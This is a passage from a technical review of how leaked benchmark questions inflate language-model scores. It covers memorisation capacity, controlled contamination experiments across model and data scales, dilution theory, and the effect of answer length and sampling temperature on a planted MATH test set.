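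At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 1B model could hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. Compare that with a leaked test set of 10,000 questions, each 50 tokens long. If the model's loss on such text is 2.4 before it has seen the questions, each token takes 2.4/ln 2, or about 3.5 bits, to specify. The whole set takes

$$10{,}000 \times 50 \times 3.5 \approx 1.7 \text{ million bits},$$

which is 0.05% of the model's capacity. Even if the questions were random strings from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, at 15.6 bits per token, they would fill only 0.2%.

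Other estimates of capacity are lower. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier one of about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8, based on the most that its models stored at any of the dataset sizes tested. The paper does not treat this figure as an upper limit. In all of these estimates, capacity grows in proportion to model size, but the constant depends on the data, the training and the method of counting. Even at half a bit per parameter, the test set above would take up only about 0.35% of a 1B model's capacity.

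So a model of this size has ample room for a leaked benchmark, but the benchmark competes for that room with the rest of the training data. A compute-optimal 1B model trains on 20 billion tokens. At 3.5 bits per token, that is about 70 billion bits, roughly 19 times what the model can hold. With ten times as much data, the ratio would be about 190.

Morris and colleagues trained models on web text from which they had removed all duplicates. Each model memorised individual texts until it reached its capacity. With larger datasets, it stored less about each text and relied more on general patterns. With enough data, it could recite training texts no more often than texts it had never seen. These results apply to an average text without duplicates, so they don't cover a test question with 100 copies in the corpus.

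Training can also end before a model has filled its capacity. In one of the random-string experiments, the models trained on the largest datasets had not reached the plateau when training ended, and Morris and colleagues expected them to store more with further passes.

### Learning to memorise random sequences

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, studied the rate of memorisation by training models on 100,000 sequences of 100 random bits, with each bit to be predicted from the ones before it. General skill cannot help a model guess random bits better than chance, so if a larger model learned a sequence from fewer exposures, better guessing could not be the reason.

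The sequences followed a Zipf distribution, in which the probability of drawing a sequence is inversely proportional to its rank. The most common sequence therefore appeared ten times as often as the tenth and 1,000 times as often as the thousandth. The full run of a 12-layer model included about four million presentations of the most common sequence and about 40 of the rarest. The researchers counted a sequence as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly.

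Capacity again grew in proportion to parameter count, at about 1 bit per parameter in the 12-layer models and 0.5 in single-layer models. Larger models also generally needed fewer presentations to memorise a sequence of a given rank. This second result reproduces the main finding of Tirumala and colleagues without predictable text as a confounder.

The models also got faster at memorising as training went on. Rare sequences took longer to learn, but they needed fewer presentations. In the 12-layer models, a sequence that was ten times rarer needed only about a fifth as many presentations, so the model memorised it after about twice as much training and not ten times as much. Each presentation late in training must therefore have had a larger effect. If the number of presentations needed falls with rank $k$ as $k^{-\alpha}$, the rate of memorisation at time $t$ grows as

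$$r(t) \propto t^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

The measured $\alpha$ is about 0.7, which makes $\beta$ about 2.3, so the rate rises about fivefold each time training time doubles. In the one-layer models, $\alpha$ was about 0.85 and the acceleration was steeper. The exponents barely changed with model size, but in larger models the acceleration continued to rarer sequences before it levelled off.

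Nguyen and colleagues call this meta-memorisation, because memorising some sequences makes a model better at memorising others. To test it, they replaced all the sequences with new random ones after 40,000 training steps. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, but then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new sequences from a single presentation, whereas before the switch it had needed at least two. Typical sequences took more presentations, both before and after the switch.

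The models can't have carried over any knowledge of the content, so they must have learned something about storage. Nguyen and colleagues looked for it in the two main parts of a transformer layer. Attention gathers information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward network processes the result. A model trained on the second set of sequences lost the first set, but it recovered some of it when the researchers restored its old feed-forward weights and kept the new attention weights. This suggests that the memories are mostly in the feed-forward network. Attention had learned a way of identifying which sequence the model was reading that also worked for new sequences. According to the researchers, larger models learn faster because their attention can pass on more information about the sequence.

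The effect may be stronger or weaker on real text, where a language model has to learn grammar and facts while it memorises. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this. Their exact rates may also depend on the 90% threshold and the learning rate.

### Whether larger models memorise faster in ordinary training

In Pythia models from 160M to 6.9B parameters, Eichin and colleagues found that the larger models forget less, in agreement with Tirumala and colleagues, but did not find that larger models memorise faster.

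The sampling method may explain part of the disagreement. Each model's sample came from sequences that model had memorised by the end of training, so the 6.9B model's sample could include sequences that the 160M model never memorised. If those sequences are harder to memorise, the comparison could hide a speed advantage for the larger model.

Results from Biderman and colleagues show how this could happen. After 16% of training, the 12B model could recite 55% as many of the early sequences as it could at the end, and the 6.9B model 56%. Relative to their final totals, the two models memorised at about the same rate, but the 12B model's final total was about 11% higher, so it had probably already memorised more sequences after 16% of training.

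A fair test would train models of different sizes on the same texts, with the same number of copies of each. Nguyen and colleagues ran this kind of test with random bits in small models and found that the larger ones memorised faster. It is still unknown whether the same holds for natural text in ordinary pretraining.

### Keeping what each exposure adds

A larger model could need fewer repetitions because it forgets less between exposures, even if it learns no more from each exposure than a small model does. Suppose each exposure to a question adds 10 units of memory, and a model needs 30 to answer correctly. A small model that loses 90% of its memory between exposures never gets much above 11, however many copies it sees. A large model that loses 20% has 29.5 units after four copies and passes the threshold at the fifth.

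In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in small networks trained on a mixture of 32 simple mathematical tasks. They withheld a rare task for many steps at a time, then presented it in a concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to improve further with the next batch.

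They attribute this to competition for limited space. In their mathematical model, a network of a given width keeps the features that reduce its total loss the most. How much a feature contributes depends on how common its task is and how much of that task the feature explains. A small network uses all its width on common tasks, and whatever it learns about a rare one is soon overwritten. A wide network has width left over once it has learned the common tasks well. Those tasks then produce only weak updates, which overwrite less of what it has learned about rare ones.

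Huang and colleagues checked this with OLMo language models from 4M to 4B parameters. They inserted artificial tasks, such as comparing tokens according to an arbitrary hidden order, into the training text at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch down to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the rarer tasks much better. Models also ended up with a higher loss on a task when its examples came in widely separated groups than when the same number came steadily.

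These tasks had a rule to learn, and the larger models also did better on examples outside the training data. A leaked test question may have no such rule, and its copies repeat the same text instead of giving new examples. If retention works the same way for exact copies, a few copies scattered through a long training run should help a large model more than a small one.

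## Controlled leaks: what more parameters and more data each do

Researchers measure how scale changes the effect of a leak by deliberately adding benchmark questions to the training data. Bordt and colleagues ran three series of these experiments. One increased the number of parameters, one increased the amount of data, and one increased both in the compute-optimal ratio.

### How they planted the questions

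All three series drew on the same pool of about 44,000 questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU supplied 22% of the pool, PiQA and HellaSwag about 20% each, and WinoGrande 18%. (HellaSwag asks which sentence best continues a short description of an event.) The rest came from Social IQa, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), and ARC-Easy (school science questions). The 10,000 held-out questions had the same mix of benchmarks as each leaked group.

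Each inserted text was a single question with its right answer, placed at a random position in the training data with a marker on either side to separate it from the neighbouring documents. Bordt and colleagues trained models with GPT-3's architecture and between 124M and 1.6B parameters from scratch on FineWeb-Edu. They did not remove benchmark questions already in this web text, so the contamination gap measures the effect of the copies they added.

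The four levels of repetition were 4, 12, probably 36, and 144 copies. Bordt and colleagues give the third level as 36 in their description of the method but as 32 in their results. Bordt and Pawelczyk, who later reused the same questions, list 36.

### More parameters, same data

In the first series, every model trained on 7 billion tokens. With four copies of each leaked question, the gap was 5 percentage points for the 124M model and 20 for the 1.6B model. The gap also grew with the number of copies, and for a 350M model it was 11 points at 4 copies, 25 at 12, 44 at the next level tested and 51 at 144.

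The leak and its share of the training data were the same for every model in this series. The extra parameters alone made the four copies about four times as effective. This agrees with the research on ordinary training text, in which larger models memorised more from the same exposures.

The direction of the increase is more informative than its size. The 1.6B-parameter model trained on 7 billion tokens, only about four per parameter, which is a Chinchilla multiple of 0.2. GPT-3 trained on even less data for its size, but developers now train 1.6B-parameter models on far more, so a 20-point gap from four copies is not a good estimate for a current model.

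### More data, same model

In the second series, Bordt and colleagues trained 124M-parameter models on increasing amounts of text. At twice the compute-optimal amount, or about 5 billion tokens, accuracy on questions that appeared 12 times in the training data was 18 points above the held-out score. At 15 times the compute-optimal amount, or about 37 billion tokens, accuracy on the same questions was within the held-out score's confidence interval.

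The copies were spread over the whole run, so this result did not depend on the leak ending early. But the copies are further apart in a longer run. With 12 copies in 5 billion tokens, a given question appears about once every 0.4 billion tokens. In 37 billion tokens, it appears about once every 3 billion, which is more text than a whole compute-optimal run for a model of this size. More training also follows the last copy, nearly 3 billion tokens on average compared with about 0.4 billion in the shorter run.

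Bordt and colleagues describe the gap as declining monotonically with more data, but a 124M model trained on the compute-optimal amount, half as much data as the 18-point model, had a smaller gap of 14.7 points at 12 copies. Either the gap rises a little before it falls, or two training runs can differ by about three points by chance, a variation the confidence intervals don't account for. The main result holds in both cases, because the drop from 18 points to nothing detectable is much larger than three points.

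### Both in the compute-optimal ratio

In the third series, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, from 2.5 billion tokens for the smallest model to about 32 billion for the largest. The table shows each model's accuracy, with the gap to its held-out accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 or 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 42.2% | 48.1% (5.9) | 56.9% (14.7) | 80.7% (38.5) | 96.5% (54.2) |
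| 350M | 44.7% | 55.7% (11.0) | 69.9% (25.2) | 89.2% (44.5) | 95.5% (50.8) |
| 774M | 49.2% | 64.8% (15.6) | 81.3% (32.1) | 93.0% (43.8) | 96.1% (46.9) |
| 1.6B | 52.1% | 67.6% (15.6) | 82.3% (30.3) | 91.9% (39.8) | 95.4% (43.3) |

How the gap changes with model size depends on the number of copies. At 4 copies, it nearly triples between 124M and 774M parameters and then stays the same. At 12 copies, it rises and then dips slightly, and at 144 copies, it falls with each increase in size.

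The fall at 144 copies is the ceiling effect again, since all four models got at least 95% of those questions right. One way to allow for this is to divide the gap by the percentage of held-out questions the model got wrong, which is the most that a leak could add:

$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{\text{leaked accuracy} - \text{held-out accuracy}}{100 - \text{held-out accuracy}}$$

For the 124M model at 4 copies, this is 5.9/57.8, or about 10%.

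| Model | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 or 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 10% | 25% | 67% | 94% |
| 350M | 20% | 46% | 80% | 92% |
| 774M | 31% | 63% | 86% | 92% |
| 1.6B | 32% | 63% | 83% | 90% |

By this measure, the effect of 4 or 12 copies more than doubles from 124M to 774M parameters, then stays flat. At 144 copies, the models score too close to the maximum for a useful comparison.

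The contamination share fell at every step of this series, by about thirteenfold in total, yet four copies had roughly three times the effect on the largest model that they had on the smallest. Each of these questions appeared about once every 0.6 billion tokens in the 124M model's training data and about once every 8 billion in the 1.6B model's. The larger effect is what one would expect if larger models retain more between exposures. The contamination share therefore can't be the only factor. Neither can the Chinchilla multiple, which was 1 for all four models while the gap changed.

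It is unclear whether the levelling-off continues in larger models. The only evidence for it is one increase in model size, from 774M to 1.6B parameters, and the gaps are uncertain by one or two points.

### Larger models and single copies

Bordt and colleagues did not test single copies in their main experiments. They suggested that one copy might add as much as 3 points under compute-optimal training, based on the 15-point gap at four copies in the 774M model. The Hubble models provide a direct test at larger sizes.

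Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained a contaminated model and a matching clean model for each combination of size (1B or 8B parameters) and data (100 or 500 billion tokens). The planted texts, including the copies, books and biographies, totaled 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. The researchers calculated that 500 billion tokens is 22 times the compute-optimal amount for the 1B model and 3.7 times the amount for the 8B model. By the same calculation, 100 billion tokens is about 4.4 times the compute-optimal amount for the 1B model and 0.7 times the amount for the 8B model.

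The design varies size and data separately, so it can show the effect of each. On nearly all tasks, memorisation in the 8B models grew more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. When both sizes trained on 500 billion tokens, the 8B model memorised more than the 1B model at the same number of copies on every task, and needed fewer copies before its memorisation became measurable. Both effects are in the same direction as those Bordt and colleagues found, but here the models were up to five times as large and the copied text included books and biographies as well as test questions.

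One leaked copy raised accuracy on HellaSwag, PiQA and PopQA in Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens. (In PopQA, the model writes its own answers to short factual questions.) Wei, Li and colleagues also provide figures from the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens. They repeatedly assembled 500-question tests in which 30% of the questions had leaked, and compared the model's score with its clean twin's. Both scores used the clean model's answers to the questions that had not leaked, so the whole difference came from the leaked ones. The table gives the typical error in the overall score, in percentage points.

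| Benchmark | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 2.4 | 11.6 | 24.0 |
| MMLU | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 |
| HellaSwag | 0.9 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| PiQA | 0.9 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| WinoGrande, fill in the blank | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| WinoGrande, multiple choice | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

Since only 30% of the questions had leaked, dividing the overall gain by 0.3 roughly estimates the gain on the leaked questions. For MMLU, that is about 21 points at 16 copies and 44 points at either 64 or 256 copies. So an 8B model trained on several times the compute-optimal amount of data can still gain a lot from a leak of 16 copies.

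The figures for one copy are harder to interpret because they include chance disagreements between the two models. Suppose the models gave different results on 15 of the 150 leaked questions, and each was equally likely to be right. The typical error would then be about 0.8 points even if the leak had no effect. The 0.9 points for HellaSwag and PiQA could therefore be almost entirely noise, though the 2.4 points for PopQA probably are not. So the fivefold increase in data may have removed most of the effect of a single copy on two of the three benchmarks where it was visible at 100 billion tokens.

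The effect also depends heavily on which questions leak. Wei, Li and colleagues sorted the most-repeated MMLU questions by how confidently the clean model answered them. When the leaked 30% were easy for the clean model, the error in the score was 0.5 points. When they were hard, the error was 29.2 points, close to the maximum of 30, so the leak turned almost all of those questions from wrong to right. This is the ceiling effect at the level of single questions. As models improve, fewer questions on a given benchmark are hard for them, so the same leak raises the score less. A smaller gap in a better model may therefore reflect a test that is easier for that model rather than weaker memorisation.

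### A replication with OLMo-2

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the contamination experiment in their 1.5B model, a retrained version of OLMo-2-1B. They used the same questions as the original study: 10,000 held out, 8,000 inserted 4 times, 5,000 inserted 12 times, 2,000 inserted 36 times, and another 2,000 inserted 144 times. The model trained on 210 billion tokens, seven times the compute-optimal amount.

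The model is close in size to the 1.6B model from the original study, so the two papers together show what more data does at roughly this size:

| Model | Training tokens | Chinchilla multiple | Gap at 4 copies | Gap at 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6B, Bordt and colleagues | 7B | 0.2 | 20 points | not stated |
| 1.6B, Bordt and colleagues | 32B | 1 | 16 points | 43 points |
| 1.5B, Bordt and Pawelczyk | 210B | 7 | about 1 point | about 19 points |

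The ceiling does not explain the last row, because the OLMo-2 model got 55% of the held-out questions right, only slightly more than the 52% of the compute-optimal 1.6B model. Yet it got only about 74% of the questions it had seen 144 times right, compared with 95% for the earlier model. Some of this drop could come from other differences between the two studies, in training text, architecture and question format. The OLMo-2 gaps were even smaller than those Bordt and colleagues had found in their own runs at eight times the compute-optimal amount, which suggests that something besides the Chinchilla multiple changed.

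Bordt and Pawelczyk also planted the same texts in the training data of models with 179M, 546M and 2.7B parameters. The effect of contamination increased with model size. These models were trained on 210 billion tokens, so their Chinchilla multiples are about 59, 19 and 4. The dependence on size that Bordt and colleagues found with 7 billion tokens also appears with far more data.

A separate set of questions leaked only between the first and second compute-optimal amounts of training. After five more such amounts, the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant, and Bordt and Pawelczyk conclude that the effect of such a heavy leak might never fade entirely. This conflicts with the published claim, based on the 124M model, that even 144 copies can be forgotten.

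The evidence for this residue is not strong, though. The effect was also significant for questions with 4 copies, but not for those with 12 or 36, whereas memorisation should have a larger effect with more copies. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that some groups of questions were easier by chance. If so, differences in difficulty could also explain the result at 144 copies and the 1-point gap at 4 copies in the main experiment. The model's clean twin was not trained on the planted copies, so its accuracy on each group would show how much the groups differ in difficulty.

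### Leaked translations

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, studied a very different task and found much larger effects at 8B parameters than at 1B. They trained both models on the same 325 billion tokens of multilingual text and leaked test sets from WMT 2023, an annual machine-translation competition. They first removed the examples that already appeared in the training data, which left 9,491 in ten language pairs such as English to German. They inserted each example 1, 10 or 100 times. Some leaks came at a single point, after 30%, 60% or 90% of training, and others were spread evenly between 30% and 90%.

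Kocyigit and colleagues measured translation quality mainly with BLEU, which compares short word sequences in the model's translation with those in a human reference. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a model that recites the reference scores 100. When both the source sentence and its translation had leaked in the format of the test, scores rose by up to about 9 BLEU points in the 1B model and up to 30 in the 8B model. The average increase was 2.5 times as large in the 8B model. Leaking only the source sentences or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects.

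The leaked pairs are also good training material, so part of the increase could be a real improvement in translation. To check, the researchers tested the models on WMT 2024, which had not leaked, in the five language pairs that the two test sets share. The average gain was up to 26 BLEU points larger on the leaked test than on the clean one. In the worst cases, most of the increase came from memorising the test.

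A model had to know something of a language before leaked examples in that language could raise its scores. Kocyigit and colleagues also leaked examples in Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, for which they had deliberately included no training data. Even with 100 copies, the 8B model scored below 2 BLEU points on all three, and its scores hardly changed. But leaks did not always inflate scores more where the models knew more. Scores rose more for translation out of English than into English, although the models were better at translating into English.

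### Whether design or task explains the difference

The increase with model size is consistent with the multiple-choice results. Both translation models saw the same data, as did the models in the first series by Bordt and colleagues, where the gap also grew with size. The translation comparison doesn't show what happens when data grows along with the model. The 325 billion training tokens are about 16 times the compute-optimal amount for the 1B model, but only about twice the optimal amount for the 8B model. Kocyigit and colleagues note that this budget was probably too large for the smaller model, but they kept it the same to isolate the effect of size.

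The timing of the leaks also made inflation more likely in the larger model. The table shows how much training was left after each single-point leak, in multiples of the compute-optimal amount.

| Leak after | Tokens still to come | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of training | 228B | 11 | 1.4 |
| 60% of training | 130B | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| 90% of training | 33B | 1.6 | 0.2 |

In Bordt and colleagues' small model, the gap closed after training on about five times the compute-optimal amount of clean text. The 8B translation model never trained on more than 1.4 times the compute-optimal amount after a leak. Its scores did start to fall. After an early leak of 100 copies, its German-to-English score peaked at about 70 BLEU, then fell to about 40 over roughly the next 100,000 training steps. The inflation that remained therefore doesn't show that a longer run would have failed to remove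 it.

The 1B model's results are harder to reconcile with the multiple-choice results. Kocyigit and colleagues report that full leaks raised scores consistently, regardless of timing or number of copies, even though the 1B model still had 11 times the compute-optimal amount of training left after the earliest leaks. Some of the increase may be real learning from good translations, which need not fade in the same way. The number of copies also matters, since 100 copies of an example is far more than the 12 whose effect became undetectable in the 124M model at a similar Chinchilla multiple.

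The scoring method probably adds to the difference. In a multiple-choice test, a leak raises the score only if it moves the right option above all the wrong ones. In translation, a model that recalls half of a reference sentence already gains BLEU points. The Hubble results fit this explanation, because PopQA, where the model also has to write its answer, showed the largest inflation of the benchmarks in the table. But PopQA was also hard for the clean model. Leaking 30% of the questions inflated the score by 24 points, so accuracy on the leaked questions rose by about 80 points, which is possible only if the clean model got no more than about a fifth of them right. MMLU had the second-largest inflation even though it is multiple-choice, so low initial accuracy may matter more than the need to write an answer.

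More training data also weakens a leak when models have to write out their answers. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, models wrote out solutions to mathematics problems, and their scores rose with the number of leaked copies. Training on more fresh data weakened this effect, more readily in the larger models.

The format of the leak also matters. The largest translation gains all came from examples written exactly as in the test, with the language names in front of the two sentences. When the researchers inserted the source and its translation as separate texts, scores rose less, and less still when the two were far apart in the training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues found that models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions could not answer the original versions. Translations copied from the web may often lack the test's exact format, so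 the 30-point figure is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

The ratio of 2.5 between the two model sizes is also approximate. The two models started from different scores, and Kocyigit and colleagues point out that a gain of 10 BLEU points does not mean the same improvement at every starting score. The difference between the sizes was smaller when they measured it with MetricX, a neural network trained to rate translations, which they attribute to its narrower scale. They also trained with only one random initialisation and one data order.

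The experiment's design is enough to explain why the 8B model gained more than the 1B model. The task and its scoring may explain why the gains were so large. To separate the effect of model size from that of data per parameter, researchers would have to train the 8B model at the same Chinchilla multiple as the 1B model, which would take about 2.6 trillion tokens.

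## Dilution: a fixed leak in a growing corpus

In the runs by Bordt and colleagues, 12 copies of a question added 18 points to a 124M model's accuracy after 5 billion tokens and nothing measurable after 37 billion. Yet four copies had a larger effect on a 1.6B model than on a 124M one, although they made up a much smaller share of its data. Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for both results in *The Contamination Paradox*, a paper from a NeurIPS workshop. In their account, how well a model memorises a test set depends on its capacity, which they equate with its number of parameters, and on the "incentive", which is how much memorising the test set would lower the total training loss. (The word is a metaphor. Training moves the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, and the incentive is the size of the available reduction.)

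They describe the contamination share as a dose and the benchmark score as the response, with model size determining how strongly the score responds to a given dose.

### Why the incentive falls as the corpus grows

Training lowers the average loss over all tokens. If a fraction $s$ of the tokens are leaked test tokens, that average is

$$L = (1-s)\,L_{\text{web}} + s\,L_{\text{leak}}.$$

Memorising the leak lowers $L_{\text{leak}}$ by $\Delta$, and so lowers the total loss by only $s\Delta$. For example, a leak might contain 12 copies each of 10,000 questions of 50 tokens, and perfect memorisation might lower their loss from 2.4 to zero. In a corpus of 5 billion tokens, this leak is 0.12% of the data, and memorising it would lower the total loss by about 0.003. In 37 billion tokens, it is 0.016% of the data, and the reduction would be about 0.0004.

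Storing the leaked questions takes the same amount of model capacity however large the corpus is, because the questions contain the same information. The benefit per stored bit therefore falls in proportion to the contamination share. The benefit of using those bits to predict web text doesn't depend on the leak, so in a large enough corpus, storing the questions lowers the total loss by less than using the same capacity for web text.

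Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, turned this reasoning into a formula. They assumed that a model of capacity $M$ ends up with the lowest total loss its capacity allows, and that its loss on web text falls towards a floor as $A M^{-\alpha}$. One more unit of capacity then reduces the web loss by $\alpha A M^{-(\alpha+1)}$, which gets smaller as the model grows. A fact is worth storing only if it occurs often enough to beat that reduction, so the lowest frequency at which a model learns it is

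$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

To check this, they mixed 10,000 made-up biographies into web text at widely varying frequencies and looked for the frequency at which recall dropped below 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15, while the exponent predicted from the loss on web text was 1.28. Doubling the model's size cut the threshold by a factor of about 2.2.

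Repetition alone didn't improve recall below the threshold. One run extended a 70M model's training to 512 billion tokens, with biographies making up 20% of the data. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, and the model still recalled almost none of them. Recall depended on how often each biography occurred relative to everything else in the data.

This also shows that a leak's total share of the corpus is an imperfect measure of dose. When Gu and colleagues discarded three quarters of a set of 1.28 million biographies and repeated the rest more often, a 410M model's accuracy rose from near zero to 24%. Ten copies of one benchmark should therefore inflate its score more than single copies of ten similar benchmarks would inflate theirs, even though both leaks make up the same share of the corpus.

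### How strong and null effects fit together

The three series by Bordt and colleagues vary capacity and incentive in different combinations. In the table, incentive is the number of times each leaked question occurs per billion training tokens.

| Change | Parameters | Occurrences per billion tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, 7B tokens, 4 copies | 124M → 1.6B | 0.6, unchanged | 5 → 20 points |
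| More data, 12 copies | 124M, unchanged | 2.4 → 0.3 | 18 points → not detectable |
| Both together, 4 copies | 124M → 1.6B | 1.6 → 0.13 | 6 → 16 points |

The first two rows follow directly because only one factor changes in each. In the third row, the two factors have opposite effects, so the verbal account is compatible with either a rise or a fall. By the formula, the threshold frequency should fall about 19-fold from 124M to 1.6B parameters if the exponent of 1.15 applies, while the actual frequency falls 13-fold. The larger model is therefore about one and a half times as far above its threshold, which matches the direction of the change but does not explain why the effect stopped growing after 774M parameters.

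The threshold for recall doesn't carry over to multiple-choice questions, which can show a contamination gap at frequencies below it. The 70M models recalled almost nothing from biographies that occurred about once every 130 million tokens. Yet questions that occurred only once every 600 million tokens raised the 124M model's accuracy by six points, and the difference in model size is too small to account for this. The biography test required the model to write out facts that it had seen in varied wordings, whereas in a multiple-choice test, a small rise in the probability of the right option can be enough to make the model choose it.

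A more basic limit is that the account leaves out when in training the leak occurs. It describes the best use of a model's capacity for a given mixture of text, so it implies that a leak would have the same effect at the start of training as at the end.

### Planting whole copies of MATH

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports a large dose-response experiment by nine researchers, including the six behind the capacity-and-incentive account. They used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for which a model has to write a solution ending in an answer. Its test set has 5,000 problems, about 1.4 million tokens in total with their solutions.

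The researchers trained models of 34M, 62M, 93M, 153M and 344M parameters from scratch on educational web text, at 20 tokens per parameter, with one run for each setting. They shuffled 0, 1, 3, 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000 or 3,162 copies of the test set through the training data and removed an equal amount of web text to keep the total number of tokens the same. They then used software to check whether each model's final answer was mathematically equivalent to the official one, after repairing the software because it was rejecting about 30% of the benchmark's own reference solutions.

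With up to about 10 copies, scores stayed close to those of clean models. They rose sharply at around 100 copies and were nearly perfect at 316 when the model always chose the most probable token. The researchers attribute these gains to superficial memorisation rather than general improvement at mathematics.

The loss on the test solutions changed much earlier than the scores did. For the same number of copies, the loss fell by a larger proportion in larger models. That agrees with the multiple-choice results at low copy counts, since here too the corpus grew along with the model.

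### How large the doses were

The copy counts are high relative to the size of the training runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 34M model was trained on only 680 million tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 316 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34M | 0.68B | 0.21% | 2.1% | 21% | 65% |
| 62M | 1.24B | 0.11% | 1.1% | 11% | 36% |
| 93M | 1.86B | 0.08% | 0.8% | 7.5% | 24% |
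| 153M | 3.06B | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.6% | 14% |
| 344M | 6.88B | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 6.4% |

The two largest doses do not fit in every model's training budget. A thousand copies come to 1.4 billion tokens, more than the entire budget of the 34M and 62M models. The 3,162 copies come to 4.4 billion tokens, which fit only in the 344M model's budget, where they make up 64% of the data. The highest count that all five models can share is 316 copies.

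For comparison, a single copy of 10,000 multiple-choice questions is about 0.003% of a compute-optimal 774M model's training data. One copy of MATH takes up six times that share of the data for the largest of these models and over 60 times for the smallest. Scores rose sharply at 100 copies, when the test set made up between 2% and 21% of the training data. A leak that large is more like deliberately training on the test than accidentally collecting it in a web crawl.

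In a 15-trillion-token corpus like that of Llama 3 70B, it would take over 200,000 copies of MATH to reach 2%. This count assumes that a given share has the same effect at any model size, but larger models respond to smaller shares. If the threshold for biographies kept falling with the same exponent from 344M to 70B parameters, the equivalent number would be closer to 500. Neither number is a forecast, because the exponent comes from a different task and much smaller models. The assumption about model size alone accounts for the more than 400-fold difference between them.

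### Answer length and temperature

Multiple-choice gaps appeared at 4 copies, but MATH scores hardly changed at 10, even though the MATH leak was a far larger share of the data. Models this small can seldom solve a competition problem themselves, so to answer correctly they usually have to recite a solution of tens or hundreds of tokens. One wrong token can spoil the whole answer, so a steady improvement in memory can produce a sudden rise in scores. An earlier version of the work, *Causally Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Benchmarks*, reports that longer solutions needed more contamination to reach the same score.

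The risk of an error is not the same at every token, because each correct token makes it clearer which solution the model is reciting. For most of the models, the researchers could describe the loss at the $t$-th token as

$$L_t \approx E + A\,t^{-a}.$$

Here $E$ is the loss that remains however far into the solution the model gets, $A$ sets the additional loss at the start, and $a$ sets how quickly it fades. The sum of the losses determines the chance of reciting a whole solution. The made-up values below show the three patterns these parameters distinguish.

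| Pattern | Values | 50-token solution | 500-token solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk of error | $E=0.01$, $A=0$ | 61% | 0.7% |
| Risk fades slowly | $E=0$, $A=0.1$, $a=0.5$ | 30% | 1.4% |
| Risk fades quickly | $E=0$, $A=0.1$, $a=1.5$ | 84% | 83% |

When $a$ is above 1, the remaining risk adds up to a finite amount, and length almost stops mattering. The researchers call this "deterministic lock-in" and found it at high levels of contamination.

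Temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, can move a model from one pattern to another. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, at 1 it samples from its unmodified probabilities, and above 1 unlikely tokens become more common. The researchers estimate that a temperature of $\tau$ changes the exponent from $a$ to about $a/\tau$. A model with an exponent of 0.8 would have an effective exponent of 1.6 at a temperature of 0.5 and could recite long solutions, but at a temperature of 1 it would usually depart from the memorized text before the end.

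In the experiment, scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut scores by up to a factor of 40 at 1,000 copies and by a factor of about 2 at 10 copies or fewer. In the largest model at 316 copies, the same change removed about 45% of the accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

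The difference between 40 and 2 is partly due to the starting points, since a model that solves almost nothing has little accuracy to lose. Randomness also harms solutions that don't rely on memorization, so a drop at high temperature doesn't prove contamination. Neither effect protects a multiple-choice benchmark that compares the probabilities of fixed options, because the model doesn't generate anything.

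### One copy against unlimited compute

The most striking claim in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* concerns a single copy. For each number of copies $R$ from 0 to 316, the researchers fitted a curve to the loss on the test solutions across the five model sizes:

$$L(C,R) = E(R) + \frac{C_0(R)}{C^{\alpha(R)}}.$$

$C$ is the training compute, calculated as six times parameters times tokens. $C_0$ sets how much loss compute can remove, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly. As compute grows without limit, the second term disappears and the loss approaches $E$, the irreducible error. On the fitted curve, no amount of clean training would take the loss below $E(0)$, but almost all the models trained with one or more copies of the test set were already below it. The researchers conclude that one copy of the test set can lower the loss more than unlimited compute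 used on clean text.

The comparison is only as reliable as the estimate of the floor, which comes from fitting a curve with three adjustable values to five model sizes. Their training compute spans a factor of about 100, and the largest used about $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations. By the same formula, Llama 3 70B used over 400,000 times as much. A curve can fit the five points closely and still give the wrong floor.

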